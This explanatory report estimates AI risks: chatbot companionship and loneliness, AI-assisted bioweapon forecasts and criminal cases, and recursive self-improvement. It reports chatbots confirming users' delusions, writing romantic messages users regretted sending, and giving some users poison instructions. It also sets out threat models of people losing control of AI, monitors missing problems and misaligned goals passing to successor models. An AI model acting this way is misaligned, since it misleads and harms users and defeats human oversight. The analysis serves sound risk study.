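The harm across a population is the number of people exposed multiplied by the average harm per person, compared with the same person's life without the chatbot. If the chatbot makes people less lonely on average, the result is a benefit. Both numbers are uncertain, and the number of people exposed can vary more than tenfold depending on the definition of exposure.

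### Who uses chatbots for company

The best current figures come from surveys that asked about different things. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults what they ever used chatbots for, for its report *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Pew had surveyed Americans aged 13 to 17 the previous autumn for *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026). Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites a second survey of teenagers, by the Rithm Project. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Chatbots Have Moved Quickly from Novelty to Daily Emotional Support* (2026) reports a third, by the educational group Common Sense Media. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) gives a broader figure for American adults. Kirk and colleagues asked their British participants about the past year.

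| Who | What counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | Ever using chatbots for companionship | 4% | Pew Research Center |
| American adults | Ever using them for emotional support or advice | 10% | Pew Research Center |
| American adults who use the internet | Significant emotional or social involvement with AI | 27% | Elon University |
| British adults | Company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% | Kirk and colleagues |
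| British adults | The same, weekly | 8% | Kirk and colleagues |
| American teenagers | Ever using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% | Pew Research Center |
| American teenagers | Personal and relational support | 18% | Rithm Project, in Hopelab |
| American teenagers | Companionship | Over 70% | Common Sense Media, in Broadband Breakfast |

The figures of 12% and over 70% for teenagers can't describe the same behaviour. A boy who once joked with a chatbot character might count as a companion user in one survey and truthfully tell another that he has never sought emotional support from AI. Frequency also matters. Only about a quarter of the British adults who had used AI in this way did so weekly, and someone who asked for advice once after an argument has had very little exposure.

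National averages also hide large differences by age. According to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 20% of Americans aged 18 to 29 use chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 2% of those aged 65 or over. For companionship, the shares are 7% and 1%.

Developers can see what people type, but their definitions also differ. Anthropic has studied "affective" conversations, which include interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship and romantic roleplay. This category could cover anyone from a man asking how to make peace with his sister to one who calls the chatbot his wife. OpenAI has published a much narrower measure that covers only signs of unusually strong attachment.

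### What 0.15% of users means

The estimate that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened attachment comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). If ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and the share had not changed, that would be 1.8 million people:

1,200,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,800,000

The technology newsletter Platformer used a figure of 800 million users in October 2025 and described the result as 1.2 million people "developing a potentially unhealthy bond to a chatbot".

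The data don't fully support that description. OpenAI looks for possible signs that someone is attached to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. But the messages may not reveal whether the user has stopped seeing friends, and OpenAI warns that its system wrongly flags some people. Suppose that 0.05% of users are truly attached in this way, and that the system finds all of them but also flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would then flag 0.15% of users, two-thirds of them wrongly. OpenAI's figure could also be too low, because a user can withdraw from friends without saying anything affectionate to a chatbot.

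Even a correct count of users attached to AI would not show how many of them withdrew from other people because of it, since some would have withdrawn anyway.

The figure also covers only a single week. If the same people show these signs every week, the yearly total is still 1.8 million. If each person shows them for only one week, the total is about 94 million people, most of whom had a brief attachment that may have done no harm.

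### Why a small average effect can matter more

Suppose scores on a loneliness scale follow a normal distribution, and 20% of people score above a cut-off for severe loneliness. The cut-off is then 0.84 standard deviations (SD) above the average. If chatbots make everyone lonelier by 0.1 SD, the cut-off is only 0.74 SD above the new average, and about 23% of people score above it. Nearly three more people in every hundred would be severely lonely, even though few individuals would notice so small a change.

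Among 1.2 billion users, that would be about 35 million people, or 19 times as many as the 1.8 million with signs of attachment. Most of the 35 million would have moved only from just below the cut-off to just above it, while someone who gives up a marriage for a chatbot loses far more. The two groups would suffer equal total harm if all 1.8 million cases of attachment were real and caused by AI, and each was on average about 19 times as bad as a case among the 35 million.

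Whether 0.1 SD is realistic depends on the comparison. Zhao and colleagues found an effect of that size in a trial that took AI away from ChatGPT users, but the results of Kirk and colleagues are consistent with friendlier chatbots doing at most about 0.02 SD more damage to social health than colder ones. The table applies both effects to 270 million American adults, using Pew's figures for exposure and assuming that 20% of each group would be severely lonely without chatbots.

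| Who is exposed | Number of people | Extra severe loneliness at 0.02 SD | Extra severe loneliness at 0.1 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users for companionship (4%) | 11 million | 61,000 | 310,000 |
| Users for emotional support or advice (10%) | 27 million | 150,000 | 790,000 |
| All chatbot users (49%) | 132 million | 750,000 | 3.9 million |

The largest result is more than 60 times the smallest. The table shows how much the results depend on the inputs. It is not a forecast, because no trial has measured an effect that applies to all these groups.

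If chatbots instead made everyone less lonely by 0.1 SD, the share above the cut-off would fall from 20% to about 17%. If half of users became lonelier by 0.3 SD and the other half less lonely by the same amount, the average effect would be zero, but the share above the cut-off would rise to 21%. Trials should therefore report how many people got much worse as well as the average change.

### Signs of harm in real conversations

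Developers can also look for harm in the conversations themselves. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for any that could "disempower" people by giving them false beliefs, replacing their value judgements with the chatbot's, or leading them to act against their own values.

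One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as coding help, and a more capable one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a fairly loose test, because a "moderate" rating counts as a match even if the human chose "severe". To protect privacy, the software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group for the researchers.

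Anthropic gives these rates for severe cases:

| What the model looked for | Example of a severe case | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgements | A user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | A user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
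| Attachment | A user no longer knows who they are without Claude | 1 in 1,200 |
| Dependency | A user can't get through the day without Claude | 1 in 2,500 |

Sharma and colleagues treat attachment and dependency as factors that may make disempowerment more likely, not as disempowerment itself. The first three rows measure only the potential for disempowerment, in the sense that a doctor could mislead a patient who relies on her, even if she never does. The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had taken actions they regretted or that conflicted with their values in 0.018%. They think the true rates are higher, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. Errors by the rating model could make the estimates too high or too low.

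Relationships were among the riskiest subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1% of software conversations, which made up about 40% of all use. An app whose users mostly talk about their personal lives could therefore have a much higher overall rate of such potential than Claude.

In some of these conversations, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages and told the user how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users sent Claude's messages to partners or relatives and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Here too, the data don't cover the people who received the messages.

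In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but users who had adopted false beliefs still tended to approve. A company that trains a chatbot on these ratings can't count on users to warn it about such conversations.

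Potentially disempowering conversations became more common among conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because Claude had changed, people had begun to confide in it more, or different people were leaving ratings.

These rates count conversations rather than people, so they are hard to compare with OpenAI's. Suppose everyone has 20 conversations a week. If severe attachment occurred at random in 1 in 1,200 conversations, about 1.7% of users would show it at least once that week. If the same few people showed it in every conversation, only 0.08% of users would show it. The study looked at each conversation separately, so we can't tell from it which case is closer to the truth.

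### How the losses could become severe

So far the estimate adds up harm to individuals. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could also lose control of its institutions through many small steps, without a sudden AI takeover. In their account, economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or by choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they need people to be reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative.

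If AI does more of the work, institutions have less reason to look after people, and people have less power to make them. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that rely on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and can become less responsive to them. Problems can also spread between systems. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. If the state then supports people who have lost their wages, those people depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Eventually, people might be unable to influence decisions or even get food and housing, with no way to regain control.

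Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas and customs needed people to pass them on, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out. AI systems that write stories, talk to each other and choose what people see could keep a harmful idea alive without relying on its followers to pass it on.

AI can supply something like unlimited patience and affection, which most people can't get from others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companions to take over some of the roles of friends, advisers, partners and therapists. They say this is not obviously bad, but it would leave people less able to shape their own culture. A woman who gets her news, advice and comfort from one AI system has fewer chances to hear a friend disagree.

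Sharma and colleagues suggest an intermediate stage in which people working with AI compete against people working without it. The AI-assisted teams could win by being faster, even if their decisions reflect human values less well, and more of the important work would then drift away from what people want.

### Earlier alarms, adaptation and the missing step

At the event that Broadband Breakfast reported, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, warned against "moral panic" and said that past debates over media effects had often overstated the harm. Earlier fears about television and social media are a reason for caution about predictions, but they don't measure the effects of chatbots. In AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025), the researcher Cathy Fang points out that people who play online games or use social media are still interacting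 with other people, whereas chatbot users interact only with the bot. Television also offers company without another person, but it can't reply to what a viewer says.

The history may also be less reassuring than Thierer suggests. AI Frontiers cites University of Rochester research finding that the average American's time with friends fell from an hour a day in 2003 to 20 minutes in 2020. The fall predates ChatGPT, and the pandemic probably accounts for part of it. Earlier technologies may have done some of the damage people feared, or friendships may have weakened for other reasons. Either way, an analyst has to allow for the existing decline before blaming chatbots for any further loss.

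People may also adapt, and many are already wary. In Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026), 39% of adults said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said they do more to help. Among adults under 30, the group most likely to use chatbots for emotional support, 49% said they hurt. Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) found that 69% of American adults expected AI to weaken human bonds. These polls measure what people believe about AI, not its effects. Rainie and Anderson also found that, despite this worry, the share of adults who had used a language model in the past week rose from 52% in early 2025 to 65% in May 2026.

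Developers can adapt too. OpenAI now trains ChatGPT to encourage contact with other people, and it estimates that a 2025 update led to about 80% fewer responses that broke its guidelines on emotional reliance. But that figure measures the chatbot's replies, and users may not have become any less attached. Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies took decades to learn about the dangers of spam and social media addiction, and that AI may change culture too quickly for people to learn in time.

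The weakest part of the case for catastrophe is the step from loneliness to a loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues base their argument mainly on AI replacing people's work and thought. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets out a similar route, in which AI takes people's jobs and they can no longer afford basic needs. That could happen to people who aren't lonely. To show that loneliness contributes, an analyst would need evidence that isolated people become less able to organise or defend their interests, that this changes what governments and companies do, and that people can't reverse it later. A rise in severe loneliness from 20% to 23% would be serious in itself, but it wouldn't be evidence for any of those steps.

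*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. If people stopped cooperating and institutions began to fail, companies might struggle to build the data centres and power stations needed for further progress.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how common and how deep human-AI relationships become, which would improve estimates of exposure. To test the later steps, researchers could follow AI companion users and similar non-users for several years and compare how many in each group drop out of clubs, unions and local politics.

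## Checking risk estimates against results and events

An analyst who puts the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic at 1% could wait decades without learning whether the figure was right. But the figure depends on smaller estimates, such as how many beginners can do the laboratory work or how many people attempt an attack, and researchers can check some of these within months.

### Predicting the laboratory trial

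The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2025 survey of biological risk, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues before anyone knew them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports their answers. The main question was what share of novices would complete all three core tasks.

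| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters' medians came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts' and then the virologists', even though the virologists knew most about the work. Most of the virologists' extra error came from their estimates of beginners in general rather than of AI's effect, because their medians imply that AI would add 10 percentage points and the superforecasters' imply 8. Perhaps people who have done laboratory work for years forget how hard it was at first.

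The ranking of the groups is less certain than it looks in the table. None of the differences between them was statistically significant, although the order stayed the same in more than three-quarters of the random resamples that Parry and colleagues drew from the answers. One trial can't show that superforecasters would do better than the other groups in the next.

The result also doesn't completely refute the typical forecast that AI would raise the success rate from 12% to 27%, because too few people finished the core tasks for the trial to rule out a 2.25-fold increase. But the forecasters clearly overestimated the success rate itself. If 27% of the AI group had succeeded, about 21 people would have finished the core tasks, and only four did.

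### From a trial result to an outbreak

The same people estimated the chance that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues found that respondents changed their minds much more about whether novices could make a virus than about whether an outbreak would happen. That is reasonable, because the outbreak question also covers laboratory accidents, states and trained biologists, none of which the trial tested. It also concerns 2028, when people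 will have better models than in mid-2025.

Estimates from the 15 people who had predicted the trial best started lower, at 0.18%, and fell to 0.10%. These estimates still varied widely, so even the people who predicted the trial well didn't agree on the larger risk. The whole group's answers moved closer together in the second survey, perhaps partly because everyone had seen the other forecasts as well as the results.

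Parry and colleagues also asked what a different result would mean. The forecasters imagined a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models, and gave the outbreak risk for several possible outcomes:

| Novices with AI who complete the core tasks | Median outbreak risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

In the middle row, 5% of the people without AI succeed, so AI multiplies the success rate by five, but the outbreak risk only roughly doubles. This pattern could arise if 0.2 points of the original 0.3% came from causes unrelated to novices' skill and the other 0.1 rose in proportion to it. Five times the skill would then give a risk of 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7%, and ten times would give 1.2%, close to the forecasters' 1.3%. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, and a group's median doesn't have to match any one person's reasoning.

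The forecasters gave these answers in advance, so if a new trial finds a fivefold uplift, readers can hold them to a doubling of their risk estimate. A trial can't show whether that doubling is right, because nobody can observe how a rise in laboratory skill changes the number of epidemics. But it could quickly test another of their predictions. After seeing the original results, they expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one.

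### The opposite mistake about benchmarks

Forecasters had earlier made the reverse error, when o3 matched a top team on the virology test years before most people in the 2025 survey had expected. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most experts thought AI would reach the abilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040, but it had probably already reached another of them, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. The survey's superforecasters, despite their good records on other questions, had also expected a wait until about 2030.

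Forecasters therefore predicted benchmark results too late and gains in laboratory skill too early. Moving every forecast date earlier would correct the first error but worsen the second. Some forecasters of the laboratory trial may have made this adjustment, because o3's virology score was already public and would have made a large effect seem likely.

A model's test scores can improve without its users becoming more capable. Analysts should therefore forecast separately when AI will pass a test, what a beginner can do with an AI that passes it, and how that changes the number of attacks. An analyst who is badly wrong about the first may still be right about the other two.

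### Plots and poisonings that involved AI

Criminal cases provide evidence of how would-be attackers use chatbots. In November 2025, police in Gujarat, India, arrested a doctor and two other men over an alleged plan to use ricin, a plant poison, for Islamic State. The Indian Express' *From invisible life to national probe* reports that officials cited the doctor's AI searches as a sign that he was trying to make ricin. Forensic tests allegedly found traces of ricin, but investigators believe he had neither isolated it nor found an effective way to deliver it. His lawyer says that a stranger lured him into an oil-making business and never told him to extract ricin. Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case* reports that national investigators later charged all three men, but the investigators' claims are still allegations.

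Indago's *Assessment of Disrupted ISKP-Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025) describes how the doctor followed detailed instructions from a handler abroad and used search engines and ChatGPT to research materials and where to find them. Indago sells software that drafts such assessments from news reports, and its staff edited only the formatting of this one, so the account needs further checking and is not strong evidence. If it is accurate, the doctor already had a human instructor and search engines, and nobody has shown what ChatGPT added.

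An Ohio man pleaded guilty to threatening public officials after sending them nearly 50 letters containing a white powder that he sometimes called ricin, according to the US Department of Justice. He discussed the threats with a chatbot and asked it what charges and sentences he might face, according to court filings reported by Hoodline (2026), but neither use would have helped him make a poison.

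A man in North Carolina is suing OpenAI because he believes ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* says his complaint includes screenshots in which the chatbot appears to answer questions about a toxic plant. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case for lack of evidence. Even if every allegation were true, this would be an attempt to poison one person, a very different threat from an epidemic.

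The evidence from bombings is clearer. NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) describes two explosions that year, one outside a hotel in Las Vegas and one at a fertility clinic in California. Officials said both attackers had used AI to research explosives. Both carried out their plans, whereas investigators think the doctor in India never had a usable weapon.

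Many other attempts may never reach a court. Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says that ChatGPT users asked the chatbot in early 2026 how to make poisons or biological weapons, and that it gave some of them instructions. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not tell the authorities, and no federal law required it to. People familiar with the exchanges couldn't tell whether the users were planning attacks or testing the chatbot.

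These cases provide little evidence about Righetti's 0.15% estimate, because ricin doesn't spread from person to person and so can't start an epidemic. They provide more evidence about intent and how attackers use AI. The longer record suggests that a lack of motive is not the only obstacle. The Tribune's *India’s ricin plot bust exposes ISIS push towards bioterrorism* cites United Nations monitors who say that Islamic State and al-Qaeda have wanted chemical and biological weapons for years but have struggled with the technical work.

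An increase in such cases would also need careful interpretation. CNN's *Ricin Fast Facts* (2026) lists incidents going back to 1978, long before chatbots. About half of American adults now use chatbots, so investigators should expect to find AI conversations on many suspects' phones even if AI makes no difference to the crimes. New cases with no known link to AI also keep appearing. *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin* (Phillips, 2026) reports an October 2026 indictment that analysts shouldn't count as an AI case without evidence of what the suspect asked a chatbot and what he learned from it.

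### What ten quiet years can show

Sceptics can point to earlier fears that proved exaggerated. Bergen (2026), a national security analyst, recalls that Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit after the attacks of September 2001. He thinks officials would have been more sceptical about a large attack by al-Qaeda if they had known the history of such weapons better. That history is useful for judging what groups can do. The absence of an epidemic since then is much weaker evidence, as the chance of ten years passing without one shows:

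- At 0.15% a year, it is 0.9985¹⁰ = 98.5%.
- At 1% a year, it is 0.99¹⁰ = 90.4%.

Ten quiet years are therefore only 1.09 times as likely under Righetti's baseline of 0.15% as under his AI scenario of 1.05%, so they would barely help anyone choose between the two. It would take about 350 quiet years for the evidence to favour 0.15% over 1% by 20 to 1. The relevant period has also been short so far, because chatbots only began to beat specialists on virology questions in early 2025.

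An epidemic would be far more informative than its absence, but that evidence would come only after people had died. The chance of at least one epidemic in ten years is 1.5% at the lower rate and 9.6% at the higher, so a single event would favour the higher rate by about 6 to 1.

Failed attempts offer a better test because they should be much more common. Multiplying Righetti's baseline figures for people and intent gives about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide to make an epidemic virus:

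(150,000 × 0.3 + 20,000,000 × 0.03 + 200,000,000 × 0.01) ÷ 1,000,000 = 2.6

His AI scenario implies about 5.2 attempts a year. Over ten years, that makes 52 attempts, compared with 26 in the baseline, a difference that would be easy to see if every attempt came to light. If only one in ten did, the public would hear of about five attempts in the AI scenario and three in the baseline, and chance could easily hide the difference. There would even be a 7% chance in the baseline that the public heard of none.

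Nobody knows what share of attempts becomes public, and an attempt can stay hidden for years. According to CNN, an Ohio man arrested in 2011 after ricin turned up in his foreclosed house admitted he had made it ten years earlier. Police and intelligence agencies could test Righetti's figures much better than outsiders by counting the plots they stopped without publicity. AI companies could add counts of the accounts they banned, if they could distinguish real plans from curiosity.

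### Which input matters most

When neither trials nor events can settle an estimate, an analyst can at least find out which inputs would distort it most if they were wrong. The usual method is to vary one input at a time across its plausible range, keep the others fixed, and see how much the estimate changes. The table shows the results of this method using figures from the estimates for each harm.

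| Question | Input | Plausible range | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a lone-actor epidemic without AI | Intent | 0.01 to 0.1 per million science graduates, with other groups in proportion | 0.06% to 0.6% |
| How far AI multiplies that chance | Laboratory success of people without PhDs | No gain from AI, up to Righetti's full gain | 2 to 8 times |
| Votes moved by a covert chatbot campaign | Share of voters who have the conversation | 0.1% to 20% | 150 to 30,000 |
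| Severe loneliness among American chatbot users | Average effect per user | 0.1 SD better to 0.1 SD worse | 3.5 million fewer people to 3.9 million more |

The yearly probability of a biological attack depends heavily on intent. How much AI multiplies that probability depends much more on what beginners can do in a laboratory than on intent, and the evidence from mid-2025 models is closer to no gain than to Righetti's 10 points. A government setting its biosecurity budget should therefore worry most about intent, while a developer deciding whether to add safeguards should want better laboratory trials.

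The Hong trial has begun to narrow the range for laboratory success without AI, but no comparable study exists for intent. Righetti's 33% estimate for operational success leaves less room for error and could be too low by a factor of three at most, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

The risk from a covert chatbot campaign depends most on how many people it reaches, and next on how long the effect lasts. Whether the campaign changes who wins an election also depends on the margin.

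For relationships, survey estimates of exposure differ by a factor of 12, from the 4% of American adults who use chatbots for companionship to the 49% who use them at all. The effect per user is still the more important unknown, because it could be harmful or beneficial. Doubling the estimated number of users only doubles the estimated total effect, but getting the direction of the effect per user wrong would make a harm look like a benefit.

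This method misses combinations of errors. It also relies on ranges the analyst chooses, so an analyst who is too sure of a figure will give it a narrow range and then find that it hardly affects the estimate.

### Judging someone else's estimate

A reader can check most published estimates with these questions:

1. **What exactly would count?** An outbreak with 100,000 deaths from any human cause is a different event from a deliberate one with 10,000 deaths, even if both estimates are near 0.2%.
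2. **What is the baseline?** "AI doubles the risk" could mean a rise from 0.001% to 0.002% or from 1% to 2%.
3. **How wide is the range, and is the main figure a median or an average?** For rare disasters, the average can be several times the median.
4. **What has the analyst predicted that someone could check?** A forecaster who was right about exam scores may still be wrong about laboratory work.
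5. **Which input changes the answer most, and what is the evidence for it?** Good data on the number of graduates can't make up for a guess about how many of them want to kill.
6. **Are the estimates that agree independent?** People who read the same draft or took part in the same survey may share its mistakes.
7. **What result would change the estimate, and by how much?** An analyst who can't name one has probably not connected the estimate to anything observable.

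## How these risks compare with recursive self-improvement

A threat model for recursive self-improvement starts awkwardly, because its early steps are things AI companies want. Better research tools lead to better products, and nobody has to wish anyone harm to hand more of the research to AI. Yet Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full self-improvement might raise the risk of humans losing control of AI systems. The threat fits the same form as the other three:

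| | Recursive self-improvement |
|---|---|
| Harm and size | People can no longer correct or shut down the most capable AI systems, or a few people use those systems to take control of a major state |
| Who | A leading AI company, with or without a small group inside it or in government that wants power |
| Steps | AI speeds up AI research, the better models speed it up again, capabilities outrun oversight, and people lose control or a few seize it |
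| AI's part | Does the research and, if people lose control, causes the harm too |
| Baseline | The same company with the same computing power and only human researchers |
| What would count against it | Several generations of better models barely change the pace of research |

Oversight already depends heavily on software. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for review, and about 50 of those reach a person. If the monitors miss a problem, staff may never see it.

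*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how recursive self-improvement could end badly. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. As people do less of the research, they could lose the expertise to spot faults, and an AI system with the wrong goals could pass those goals on to its successor. A state or company could also turn a modest lead into a decisive one. If it then automated the work of government, it would need fewer people's cooperation to hold on to power.

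### When the loop pays for itself

A self-improvement loop keeps going by itself only if research productivity rises at least as fast as the work needed for each new improvement. A better model makes research more productive, but researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so the next improvement takes more work. If productivity rises faster than the work required, progress accelerates even with no more staff or computing power. If it rises more slowly, progress slows down unless the company keeps adding both.

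Chan and colleagues express this balance as a number, r, for the case in which AI does all the research. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays steady at exactly 1, and fades below 1. They cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. With the average of those estimates, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last. The table starts from their figure of 4.5 months for a doubling today and adds an invented case with r below 1:

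| Doubling | r about 1.4 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 2 | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.2 months |
| 3 | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 5.9 months |
| 4 | 2.0 months | 4.5 months | 6.8 months |
| 5 | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 7.8 months |

In the left-hand column, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. But the 90% intervals for two of the three estimates include values below 1. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so gains counted as better software may have come from more hardware.

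In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that growth can run away towards infinity only if the time needed for each round of self-improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If that didn't change, and every round needed a new training run, there could be at most four rounds a year, however clever the researchers were. Four large improvements a year could still be more than a government can keep up with.

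A feedback loop can also speed up research greatly without sustaining itself. Suppose an outside improvement saves researchers 100 hours, the better model that results saves another 50, the next saves 25, and so on. The total approaches 200 hours, twice the original saving, but the gains shrink towards zero unless someone supplies another improvement from outside. If each round saved 110% as much as the one before, the total would grow without limit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the ratio of each round's savings to the previous round's with the reproduction number of a disease. It warns that the ratio can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that progress can be rapid while the ratio is still below 1.

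### What the evidence of 2026 shows

Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. The figure comes from about 15,000 tasks in Anthropic's internal records, which Claude rated by how far AI had automated them, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Because Claude was rating its own contribution, the figure could be too high or too low.

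The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure the speed of research. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The remaining human work limits the overall speed, and The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR then spent about 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. On 5 November it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The journalists Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR ruled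 out growth in training compute as the cause and thought much of the acceleration came from AI itself.

These findings can both be true because they use different baselines. Suppose better methods and more staff would have raised Anthropic's pace by 30% in a year without AI, and AI then multiplied that pace by 1.5. The pace would be 1.95 times the previous year's (1.3 × 1.5), but only 1.5 times what it would have been without AI. METR's data also run to late October, so AI may have become more useful since Anthropic's report.

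METR's finding is the best outside evidence so far, but few people can check it. Anthropic redacted the more detailed estimates, and METR's staff disagreed about some of them. The acceleration may be limited to tasks that software can grade, which would leave out much of what researchers do. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace could rise further.

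*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that recursive self-improvement does not yet sustain itself. The paper measures AI models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. In the paper's economic model, the loop becomes self-sustaining if a one-point gain on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to be self-sustaining, that upgrade alone would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

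Claude has improved by 16 points since early 2025, and Anthropic's engineers said it had made them four times as productive, a compounded gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate was very likely too high, so the true gain is probably lower. But 9% is an average, and the gain per point may have risen recently. If the first eight points had made engineers only 1.3 times as productive, the last eight would have added about 15% each, very close to the threshold.

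The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the returns to research, their equivalent of r, are exactly 1. If they were 1.4, close to the average Chan and colleagues use, the threshold would fall to about 11%. The two papers measure research effort differently, so this is a rough check, but it shows how little it would take to close the gap. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), say they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

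Staff surveys are a poor guide to how close AI is to recursive self-improvement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately, and that research could accelerate substantially before AI does all of it. Experts also disagree about how much gains in staff productivity speed up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that making staff work about five times as fast would be enough.

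Chan and colleagues are more concerned than Cunningham and colleagues partly because they look further ahead, to a time when AI does all the research. They calculate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. If a day of expert research takes 500,000 tokens, that equals the work of 20 million researchers (plausibly 2 million to 200 million), compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ.

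Twenty million researchers would still have to share the computers they use to test their ideas. Limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if larger models need proportionally larger experiments. Biology and other fields that depend on slow physical tests might also lag behind coding and mathematics. Local opposition could limit computing power, and at least 20 data centre projects in the United States were cancelled in the first three months of 2026. On present evidence, AI has sped up AI research, but nobody has shown that the gains are self-sustaining.

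### Four risks side by side

| | Biological attack | Mass manipulation | Erosion of relationships | Recursive self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who intends harm | The attacker | A covert operator or a chatbot's owner; nobody, if the cause is flattery | Usually nobody | Nobody, unless a few people seize control |
| Speed | Months of preparation, then weeks or months of spread | Days to months | Years | Unknown; perhaps months once the loop sustains itself |
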